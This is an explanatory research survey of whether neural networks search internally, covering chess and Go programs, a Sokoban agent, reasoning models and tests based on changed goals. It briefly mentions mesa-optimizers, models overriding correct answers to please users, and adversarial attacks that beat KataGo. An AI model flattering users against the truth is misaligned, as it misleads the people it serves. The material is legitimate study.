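Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, tested how much of a strong chess program's search a network can learn. They extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. For each legal move in each position, Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, spent up to 0.05 seconds estimating the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, called action values. If each estimate took the full 0.05 seconds, one computer would need about 24 years to calculate them all.

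The largest network was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million parameters. It learned to predict Stockfish's estimate for a given position and move. To choose a move, the program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

In fast "blitz" games on Lichess, this program reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was only 2,299. They suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and its occasional tactical mistakes are more damaging against programs.

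Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among programs and gave each one 10,000 chess puzzles, most of which were not in the training data:

| Program | How it chooses a move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy | Highest probability | 1,620 | 61.0% |
| AlphaZero's value | Best position one move ahead | 1,853 | 82.1% |
| 270-million-parameter network | Highest action value | 2,299 | 93.5% |
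| AlphaZero | Tree search, 400 simulations | 2,502 | 95.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | Tree search, 0.05 seconds per legal move | 2,706 | 99.1% |

The network fell about 400 points short of its teacher, a much smaller gap than one might expect for a program that never examines a reply. Memory alone doesn't explain its successes, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

Ruoss and colleagues used a smaller network, with 9 million parameters, to compare three things a network could learn from Stockfish. The action-value version learned the chance of winning after a given move and solved 83.3% of the puzzles. The state-value version learned the chance of winning from a given position. To choose a move, it evaluates the position that each legal move would lead to and picks the one that is worst for the opponent. It solved 77.5%. The imitation version learned to predict Stockfish's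 best move and solved 65.7%.

The version trained on action values had nearly 30 times as much data, so its advantage does not show that action values are inherently better. Each position gives one state value and one best move, but an action value for every legal move. When Ruoss and colleagues gave all three versions the same amount of data, they largely confirmed that the extra data explained the advantage. They think imitation may do worse than state values mostly because it learns only which move was best, not how good the others were.

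Other chess networks play even better without tree search. The Leela Chess Zero project tested its own networks on 1,000 difficult puzzles, and the newest ones scored significantly better than the published results for the 270-million-parameter network (Lc0, 2024). Ruoss and colleagues first wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the strongest chess program without explicit search, but they acknowledge in their revised paper that Leela's networks are stronger.

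### Is one move ahead a search?

Scoring every legal move and playing the best one has all the parts of a generate-and-evaluate search, with the legal moves as candidates and the network as evaluator. The state-value version also computes the position that each move leads to, as a tree search does at its first step. This report counts both versions as searches one move deep. Hutchinson and colleagues would disagree, since they do not count a single-step choice between options as search.

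The imitation version instead runs the network once, gets a probability for every move and plays the most likely legal one. It never evaluates the moves separately, so it comes closest to playing without any search. There was a similar contrast in Lc0's networks, where choosing moves by value was typically about 150 Elo points stronger on puzzles than playing the policy's top move, but considerably slower. That gap doesn't isolate the effect of one step of search, because the policy and the value are also trained on different targets.

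In any case, the search is very small. A position has about 29 legal moves on average, so the program runs the network about 29 times per turn. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2024) estimates that Stockfish can examine about 250,000 positions in the 0.05 seconds it was allowed for each training value. The network could be looking ahead internally, which this count would miss. Performance improved with more layers only up to about 16, which is compatible with some internal look-ahead but weak evidence for it.

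Goldberg's main objection is that the network learned chess from an expert's analysis, not by watching games. That analysis had itself required an enormous amount of search, so the title was accurate at most about how the program plays. Goldberg argues that even this is not quite true.

The exception is won positions. If several moves all have a predicted chance of winning near 100%, these estimates don't show which one wins fastest, and the network may switch between winning plans without completing any of them. Samuel's program had the same problem with two kings against one. Ruoss and colleagues checked whether the network's top five moves all scored above 99%. If Stockfish confirmed this, the program played the move Stockfish ranked highest among them, which brought a full search back into the game. Leela Chess Zero can also favour quick wins by using an extra output that predicts how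 many moves remain.

The paper first appeared in February 2024, and its October 2024 revision has a new title, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. The title most likely changed because "without search" invited the misreadings that Goldberg describes, while "amortized planning" makes clear that the planning took place before the game. The revised text still says that the network uses no explicit search at test time. That is true if "search" means tree search, except when Stockfish helps in won positions, but the program still compares every legal move before it plays.

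## Whether a trained network searches inside itself

A chess network that runs once per move does no tree search, but its layers could still work through future moves before it outputs a move. A program described as search-free would then contain a search. Hubinger and colleagues raised this possibility when they asked whether a trained network could itself be an optimizer.

Three findings are easy to confuse here. The weakest is that the network represents a future move, so that an experimenter can read the move off its internal state. A stronger finding is that the network compares several possible futures, and the strongest is that this comparison decides which move it plays. Representing a future move doesn't require comparison, since someone who has memorised a chess opening knows the next five moves without comparing anything. The comparison also may not decide the move, just as a person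 who has compared two plans may still act out of habit.

### Future moves inside a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without its tree search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves but a smaller, weaker version of it does not.

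The "third move" is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply, because both players' moves are counted. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and the third move is a white rook move to h4, which gives checkmate.

The first experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers made a near-copy of the position, for instance by adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network. Then they ran Leela on the original position while replacing one square's activations in one layer with those from the near-copy.

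In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the network's preference for the correct first move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle would, on average, lower it only to 37%.

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information between squares. Leela has 360 of them, and one in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Jenner and colleagues set only this connection to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this would lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

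Many other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could help compute what the rook would attack from there. The researchers blocked the information leaving the third move's square only in the heads for the piece that moved there. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, this did at least as much damage as the previous experiment did in its worst-hit tenth of cases. Blocking the information in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

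A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a network's activations, predicted the square of the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe could not have been computing the move by itself.

This is strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it, at least in difficult puzzles with one winning line. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether it compares different lines, which they would call search. Disturbing the square of the opponent's reply had little effect, which is odd for a search. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look any worse.

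Cruz (2025) extended these experiments to longer lines in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. The square of the fifth move mattered in most kinds of puzzle, though much more in some than in others. The square of the seventh move had only a small effect, so seven moves is probably close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The same head in layer 12 sometimes carried information from these later moves too. It responded to certain patterns anywhere in the line, such as a capture on the square of the previous move followed by a move elsewhere.

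Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela has learned a general mechanism rather than a separate rule for each move. But that head mattered more in lines ending in checkmate, while another mattered more in other lines. Ordinary tree search treats all lines alike, so this specialisation looks more like a collection of learned shortcuts.

To test whether Leela compares lines of play, Cruz looked for positions where it gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and has a clear follow-up to both. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, so later moves in both lines seem to affect Leela's choice.

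A simple comparison between lines would be enough to produce this result. Leela's move probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anything that weakens one move strengthens the others, even if the network assesses each line separately. The head in layer 12 carried information along each line but not between lines. Scoring two lines separately and playing the higher-scoring one would still be a small generate-and-evaluate search. The experiment leaves open whether the scores reflect predicted results or just familiar patterns, and Cruz acknowledges that the study doesn't establish whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

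### How the preferred move changes from layer to layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used a technique called the logit lens to examine which move Leela would choose based on the activations after each layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero and used the output stage to convert those activations into move probabilities.

Each layer's ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking until the last few layers, where the correlation rises sharply. If the layers refined a single answer smoothly, as AlphaFold's blocks mostly do, each layer's ranking should be closer to the final one than the previous layer's. Playing strength also rises unevenly. In a tournament, the moves read from layer 5 were rated 993, those from layer 10 were rated 1,082, and those of the full network were rated 2,268. Bots playing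 each layer's moves on Lichess showed a similar pattern in October 2026.

In one puzzle, a knight sacrifice forces checkmate with a rook. The favourite changes several times before the network settles on the knight move:

| Read after | Favourite move | Its probability | Probability of the knight sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | Queen captures on b2 | 28% | 0.4% |
| Layer 6 | Knight sacrifice | 27% | 27% |
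| Layer 9 | Queen check | 49% | 19% |
| Layer 12 | Rook to h6 | 52% | 28% |
| Layer 13 | Knight sacrifice | 49% | 49% |
| Final output | Knight sacrifice | 88% | 88% |

Sandmann and colleagues interpret the early favourites as the result of increasingly complex rules of thumb, first captures and then checks. The sequence might look like a search that tries one candidate after another, but these results don't show the network dropping a move because of where it leads. The lens may also miss a good move that a middle layer holds in a form only later layers can turn into a preference.

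Sometimes a middle layer ranks the right move first but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and repeated the look-ahead experiments on them. They found all the signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The right move led to a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead.

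In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network estimated a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move it chose. Getting these estimates requires running the network on the position after each move, which the policy does not do before choosing one.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the mistakes to a learned preference for safe play that grows in the late layers. To test this, they changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had missed before and miss 129 it had solved. They haven't worked out how the network implements this preference. They also ran these tests on only one network, though four others also forget puzzles.

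The training method does not favor these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the right move. The network probably never saw such positions in training, and applied a preference that works well in ordinary games. In these puzzles, then, Leela represents the winning line, and that line affects the probabilities but does not decide the move.

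### Plans in a box-pushing game

Researchers have come closer to a full account of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes across a grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play it by trial and error, without giving it a model of the game or a planning program. The network has three layers with a memory that carries over between moves, and it runs them three times before each move. It solved 99% of the test levels, compared with 84% for a rival design with a built-in way to simulate future moves.

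Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They reasoned that a planner should cope with new layouts, learn from relatively little data and do better when given more time. Their network did all three. They doubted that a definition of planning should depend on the mechanism, because a network might learn to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

The test of extra time lets the network run for several steps before its first move while the level stays still. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and report in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that six such steps raise its success rate by 4.7%. The rate drops slightly beyond 16 steps. In the levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, its runs without them had pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

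The agent also sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although it loses points with every step. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained new versions that lost fewer points for waiting than for walking, waiting replaced many of the circles. Most of the circling therefore seems to give the network time to compute.

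More time would help both a network that improves one plan and a network that compares several, so these results do not show which it does. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside the network for evidence that it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to read, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the readings trace routes between boxes and targets. The routes grow from both ends, and they match the agent's later behaviour better after extra time.

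To check whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the network's activations to represent the long route. When they changed the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of the levels designed to test its own path, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. In levels where a box had two possible routes, the agent pushed it the long way 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random changes.

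The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. In the examples, the agent first plans an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one that works. It may have evaluated the first plan and rejected it, but a process that only repaired blocked routes, without rating any of them, could produce the same change.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) distinguish a plan from a search. A plan is a sequence of future actions, whereas a search generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. They found good evidence that the network had a plan, since a probe could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. However, they found no estimate of each plan's value and no sign that the network held two plans at once. The time the network needed for a level was also unrelated to the number of positions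 that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

A year later, an overlapping team worked out much of how the network builds its plans (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). The network stores these plans in grids of numbers that match the board, with separate grids for each direction. A high number on a square in a "right" grid means that the agent will push a box right when the box gets there. Erasing the memory of the 59 grids that hold routes lowered the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 grids.

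The connections between these grids lengthen a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They can also remove a bad route, such as one along a corridor that ends at a wall. The wall produces a negative number at the end of the route, and the connections carry it back along the corridor, erasing the last few steps. Another route can then replace it. This is a form of backtracking, although the network never returns to a saved position as a tree search does.

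Routes also compete, because the numbers for different directions on the same square suppress each other, and soon only the strongest remains. In one test level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared at first, but within two steps only one remained. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" grids, both routes stayed active.

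So this network represents two futures at once, and a competition between them decides where the box goes. It is less clear whether the competition compares their outcomes. Taufeeque and colleagues liken the numbers to action values, because targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But the numbers do not reflect the length of a route, even though the agent loses points for every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. A value estimate for each plan may have been hard to find in 2024 because the preference for short routes lies in how the routes spread.

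Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, because it has an internal planning process and something like a learned value function. Whether it fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on whether this function's values count as an explicitly represented objective. The account of the mechanism is fairly secure. The same features appeared in four other networks trained from different random starts, and strengthening the route-extending connections by a factor of 1.4 let an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

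### Searching in writing

Language models can search in the text they write. A reasoning model writes a long chain of steps before it answers, and it can use them to propose an idea, check it, drop it and try another. If asked for two whole numbers with a product of 36 and a sum of 13, it might write that 3 and 12 add up to 15, which is too much, and then that 4 and 9 work. This is a generate-and-evaluate search without an outside program to store a tree or rank the attempts.

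DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, learned to reason this way mainly through reinforcement learning. Bush and colleagues compare how it corrects itself with how the Sokoban agent revises its plans. DeepSeek-R1's developers also reported trying Monte Carlo tree search, which did not work for them. They blamed the enormous number of possible continuations and the difficulty of training a model to score unfinished reasoning. However, AlphaProof had already used tree search over a network's suggestions successfully in mathematics, where Lean checks every step.

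Sandmann and colleagues point out that training a reasoning model involves a search even if using it does not. For each problem, the model writes several complete chains, and a program checks their final answers. Training then makes the steps in successful chains more likely and those in failed chains less likely. This distills the search into the model, as in AlphaZero.

Tree search can correct the network better than sampled chains can. It evaluates the positions that follow a move, so it can show that a move the network ranks low is the best one. Sampled chains contain a good idea only as often as the model already produces it, and if none of them reaches the right answer, there is nothing to reinforce. Sandmann and colleagues therefore expect that if a reasoning model had a bias like Leela's preference for safe play, training would rarely correct it.

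Written reasoning can show that a model considered several options, but not that comparing them decided its answer, because the model might have given the same answer anyway. To test this, researchers would have to change the written comparison and see whether the answer changes, much as Bush and colleagues changed the Sokoban agent's plans. Something similar to Leela's forgotten puzzles also happens in language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite experiments in which a middle layer contained the right answer, but later layers overrode it after the model had seen false examples or when a wrong answer would please the user.

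## Telling the three apart: more computation, changed goals, unfamiliar cases

Working out what happens inside a network can take years, and people still disagree about which mechanisms count as search. Three tests avoid both problems, because they only require watching what a system does. One can give it more computation, change its goal, or present it with an unfamiliar case. In their pure forms, the mechanisms should respond like this:

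| Mechanism | More computation | Changed goal | Unfamiliar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate-and-evaluate search | Improves while the evaluator can recognise better answers | Adapts at once if someone replaces the evaluator | Fails where its generator or evaluator fails |
| Iterative refinement | Improves until the answer settles | Keeps moving towards the old goal | May settle on a familiar answer |
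| Single pass of a trained network | Has nothing to extend | Gives the old answer until someone retrains it | Fails with nothing to correct it |

The three ways of finding the square root of 2 fit this pattern. Each further round of the grid search adds a decimal place, Newton's rule settles within a few steps, and the straight line always gives 1.33. If the goal changes to the cube root of 2, which is about 1.26, the grid search only needs an evaluator that cubes each candidate, and it then picks 1.3. Newton's rule as written still arrives at 1.41, and the line still gives 1.33. Real systems are harder to sort because most combine mechanisms.

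### More computation

The effect of extra search is easiest to measure in board games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. On the largest board, 9 by 9, Jones had some of these networks search trees of 1 to 512 positions. As the tree grew, each network's rating rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off.

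Training could replace search at a steady rate. Ten times as much training computation made up for cutting the search by a factor of about 15. So if a network needs a tree of 450 positions to play at some level, a network with ten times the training should need about 30, and one with a hundred times the training should need 2. The trade ends when the tree has only one position. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. Because a well-trained network with almost no search can match a less trained one that searches a lot, playing strength alone is weak evidence of which mechanism produced it.

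Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of its games. The same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won. With two numbers against one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with two wins two times in three. Perhaps each player is in effect picking the best from a pool of strategies whose size depends on its computation, though Jones says the resemblance could be a coincidence.

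Refinement usually stops benefiting from more computation sooner. AlphaFold typically needs only about three recycles, image generators gain little after a few dozen denoising steps, and the Sokoban network does slightly worse after more than 16 thinking steps. Ma and colleagues improved an image generator further by using the extra computation to compare starting noises, which turned the process into a generate-and-evaluate search. A value network, likewise, can use more computation only if something around it changes, such as a program applying it to more positions.

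However, gains that level off do not show that a system is refining one answer, because Jones's tree searches level off too. A more informative test may be whether the gains continue when the system uses more computation per move or answer than it did in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, Tillman calls this "compute extrapolation". AlphaGo Zero, for example, had about 0.4 seconds per move in training and about a minute in a tournament, and it could use the extra time. Tillman estimates that training it to the same level without this ability would have taken 10 to 50 times as much computation.

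The earliest reasoning models probably lacked this ability. Tillman describes a 2025 experiment that trained a small language model on competition mathematics in two ways. In the standard method, the model wrote up to 24,000 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning in one continuous text. Its score levelled off at about 30%, and letting it write more than in training did not help. In the other method, a program repeatedly deleted all but the last 4,000 tokens, and the model continued from there. This version was trained with a similar limit but kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, where it scored about 35%.

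The version that kept improving carries a short set of notes from one stage to the next and replaces them as it goes. The model may compare ideas within a stage, but no outside program keeps rival lines of reasoning or chooses between them. A model can therefore keep improving past the training budget without anything like a tree search.

Tillman thinks the leading companies' models gained this ability around the end of 2025, when they began to learn to summarise their own work and carry on. The evidence is circumstantial, because the companies do not publish how much computation their models use per task in training. One sign is in data collected by the UK's AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.5 needed about 370 times as many tokens to gain as much as a person gains from spending ten times as long on a task, while Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, needed about 46 times as many. Both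 estimates have large error bars.

Another way to use more computation is to run more agents. OpenAI ran about 10,000 on the Navier–Stokes problem, but according to Tillman, OpenAI's Noam Brown attributes little of their success to the number of agents.

This makes it harder to establish what a model cannot do. If its performance keeps rising with computation, failing a test for a dangerous ability rules out that ability only up to the amount of computation the testers used. Tillman expects the gains to extend furthest in areas such as mathematics and hacking, where partial progress is easy to recognise. This would make sense if the model needs a usable evaluator to benefit from the extra work. But a process can also improve its results without an evaluator. Repeated revision improved Kang and colleagues' Sudoku grids although nothing checked whether each new version was better.

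### Changed goals

Psychologists had a test for stored values long before value networks existed. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then made each rat averse to one of the foods by pairing it with illness. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. Rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than rats averse to the other food.

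Withholding the food in the final test is essential because it kept the rats from learning by experience that pressing the lever now produced a food they disliked. They must have combined two facts they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that the food is now unpleasant. A stored value for pressing, such as 8, would not have changed.

Rats sometimes behave as if they had only a stored value. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had become ill after eating sugar pellets ate far fewer of them. But when pressing a lever produced no pellets, they pressed it as much as healthy rats did. They pressed less than healthy rats only in a further test where pressing delivered pellets again, so they could learn from the result.

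Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain has two kinds of system that compete for control. A "model-free" system stores the long-run value of each action and updates it after experience, as Samuel's checkers program did. A "model-based" system stores what each action leads to and how good each result is, then calculates the values of actions when it has to choose. This is slower, but a change in the value of any result affects the next choice.

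There is also a way to store predictions without storing scores. The successor representation is a table M in which the entry M(s,s′) says how often one should expect to visit situation s′ in the future, starting from s, with later visits counting for less. If r(s′) is the reward in situation s′, the value of s is

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) · r(s′)

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment with people that shows what this table can and cannot do. Participants learned two sequences, here called A–B–C and X–Y–Z, each followed by a different reward. Suppose the reward is 10 at C and 1 at Z, and each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth. C is two steps from A, so M(A,C) is 0.81. This makes A worth 8.1 and X worth 0.81.

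In one condition, participants saw only the later parts of the sequences, with the rewards swapped. Someone with the table can put the new rewards into the formula and immediately get the correct values, 0.81 for A and 8.1 for X. In the other condition, participants again started from B or Y and the rewards stayed the same, but B now led to Z and Y led to C. This updates the table's rows for B and Y, but its row for A still predicts C. The formula therefore still gives A a value of 8.1, although A now leads to the smaller reward.

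Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated the same difference in mazes. Their program explored a maze, then learned about a reward by being placed on it. With a successor representation, it took the shortest path to the reward on the first attempt. But when a barrier blocked a familiar route, and the program had encountered the barrier only from the square beside it, the program still headed that way instead of taking a detour. A program with stored values failed both tests, and one with a full model of the maze passed both. People have similar trouble when the sequence of events changes, according to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*.

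Nim shows how the test applies to a tree search. Suppose the heaps contain 1 and 3 objects, and the rules change so that whoever takes the last object loses. The winning move used to be taking 2, which left two single objects. Now it is taking all 3, which leaves the opponent the last object. A search through every line of play finds this move once someone changes the part of the program that determines the winner when the heaps are empty. The table of stored results still lists taking 2 as the winning move, though it now loses.

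Reversing every entry does not fix the table, because with two heaps of 2, the player to move loses under both sets of rules. The entries depend on how both sides will play, and both sides now play differently. A value network for Go would have the same problem if the goal became to lose. If a search looks one move ahead in Nim and then uses the old table, it also takes 2. So the search adapts only if it is given an evaluator that is correct for the new goal.

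This weakness affects real systems. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) turned the rat experiment into a test for AI agents. An agent first learns a task with two end points, one worth 4 and the other worth 2. The larger reward then drops to 1, but the agent can discover this only by starting near that end point, in an area it cannot leave. The test measures whether the agent immediately heads for the other end point when it later starts from somewhere else. The score is the amount of further training the agent needs, weighted by how often it still fails, so 0 is perfect.

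On a small grid, a program that learned a model and planned fully with it scored 0 steps. Q-learning, a standard method that stores action values, scored about 39,500, and a program that learned the same model but updated the value of only one position at a time scored about 1,700.

van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learns its own model of a game and runs a tree search in it. The task was to drive an underpowered car up a hill. MuZero's best score was about 2,200, compared with 7,300 for a method that stores values. That is much better, but it is not the 0 one would expect from ideal planning, and doubling the number of simulations made little difference.

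Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues partly explain this in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). MuZero's search relies on value estimates that it updates only for situations it has visited, so its estimates elsewhere still reflect the old reward. They also compared three simple programs that each learned a model and learned the original task about equally well. Only the program that predicted one step at a time and kept updating the values of randomly chosen situations adapted to the change. A program that updated only the value of its current situation failed. So did one that updated random situations but predicted two steps ahead, because its predictions assumed that it would keep acting as it had in the original task. Two other planning systems, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapted poorly.

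Systems can therefore fail the test even if they search and pass it even if they don't. Russek and colleagues point out that, between choices, a program can update its stored values by replaying remembered or imagined steps. With enough replay, it adapts without predicting anything when it chooses. In the rat experiment, time passed between the illness and the final test, so we cannot tell from a change in behaviour when the animal worked out the consequences.

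Another exception is a network that receives its goal as an input. A commenter on the essay *On Goal-Models* gives the example of decision transformers, which learn from records of play to predict the next action of a player who goes on to get a given result. If the requested result is a win, the network predicts a winner's moves. It has no reward function and does not search. The commenter notes that it does not reliably choose the action most likely to produce the requested result. Yet it can change its behaviour as soon as the request changes, at least for the kinds of results in its training data.

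Iterative refinement is also a mixed case. AlphaFold's recycling has no input for a new goal, but gradient guidance lets people give a diffusion model a new reward at run time. The difference depends on whether the goal is a separate part that someone can replace, and both search and refinement processes can be built with or without such a part.

### Unfamiliar cases

KataGo, a Go program modelled on AlphaZero, is far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network but not see its weights. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific weakness.

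The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group. The attacker then surrounds and captures the ring, which decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

People responded with several defences. KataGo's developer added positions from these attacks to its training games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. They also trained a new Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case that type of network was the cause. In every case, a newly trained attacker found another version of the ring attack that worked:

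| Go program | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | No search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with added positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with added positions, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo with added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
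| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Search does help against the attack, but slowly. The 2022 version still lost most of its games with over 2,400 times as much search as it needed to be much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million simulations, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. (The results for 1 million and 10 million come from only 50 games each.)

The search inherits the errors of its value estimates. If the network gives every continuation a 99% chance of winning, including those that lose the ring, the estimates don't favour a move that saves it. The search has to look far enough ahead to reach positions where the network's estimate drops, and by the time those positions are within reach, it may be too late to save the ring.

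Search works much better when the loss is only a few moves away. Tseng and colleagues found a "gift" attack in which KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo using 512 simulations, but became less effective with more search. KataGo's developer explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, that the network's blind spot is just two or three moves deep, so search can fix it fairly easily.

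One version of the ring attack also worked less well with more search, beating the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. The amount of search needed to resist a ring attack therefore varies a lot between versions.

According to KataGo's developer, the ring attacks work because such shapes rarely occur when KataGo plays itself, and what it learns about ordinary fights between groups does not carry over to them. This fits the transformer's failure, since the transformer also learned from self-play. There are so many possible ring positions that training on some leaves out many others. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, but finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much as the defence.

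The ring is easy for people to understand. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. Human players examine far fewer positions than KataGo, so they must resist the attack by judging the ring correctly.

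Unfamiliar cases do not separate the three mechanisms cleanly, because each can rely on what a network learned from a limited set of examples. KataGo's network can fail in unfamiliar positions both on its own and inside a tree search, and AlphaFold sometimes predicts a familiar fold where a different one is correct. A program that searches every line of Nim does not have this weakness, because its evaluator checks only who took the last object.

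## Which of them is a search over outcomes

Behaviour alone does not sort these systems, and a better definition of search settles little. *Searching for Searching for Search*, a 2024 essay about finding search algorithms inside neural networks, shows why. Its author hoped that a good definition would help researchers locate a network's search, identify its goal and perhaps replace that goal.

The essay compares three methods that people call search. One generates random options and uses the best to guide the next round. Gradient descent keeps one option and repeatedly adjusts it. Binary search starts with the whole range of options and discards half of it each time, like someone guessing a number between 1 and 100 by asking whether it is above 50. A search can look for good actions, good outcomes to work backwards from, or points in between, such as the narrow passages of a maze.

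A definition that covers all of this has to be very loose. The essay defines search as a process that starts with some options, uses them to produce new sets of options, and ends by choosing a single action. The author believes this definition includes everything that could reasonably count as search, but calls it useless because it gives no guidance on how to recognise a search in a network. Newton's rule fits the definition, with the options 1, then 1.5, then 1.4167, and so do AlphaFold's recycling and diffusion. The author notes that even a thermostat could count as searching over the options "up" and "down".

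The essay suggests looking for smaller steps instead, and lists ten, including generating, evaluating, comparing, modifying and eliminating options. But some of these steps can be described as combinations of others. Merging two options, for example, amounts to modifying one and eliminating the other. Similarly, one could say that AlphaFold modifies its draft on each pass, or that it generates a new draft and eliminates the old one. It is more useful to ask why the old draft is eliminated. AlphaFold eliminates it whether or not the new one is better.

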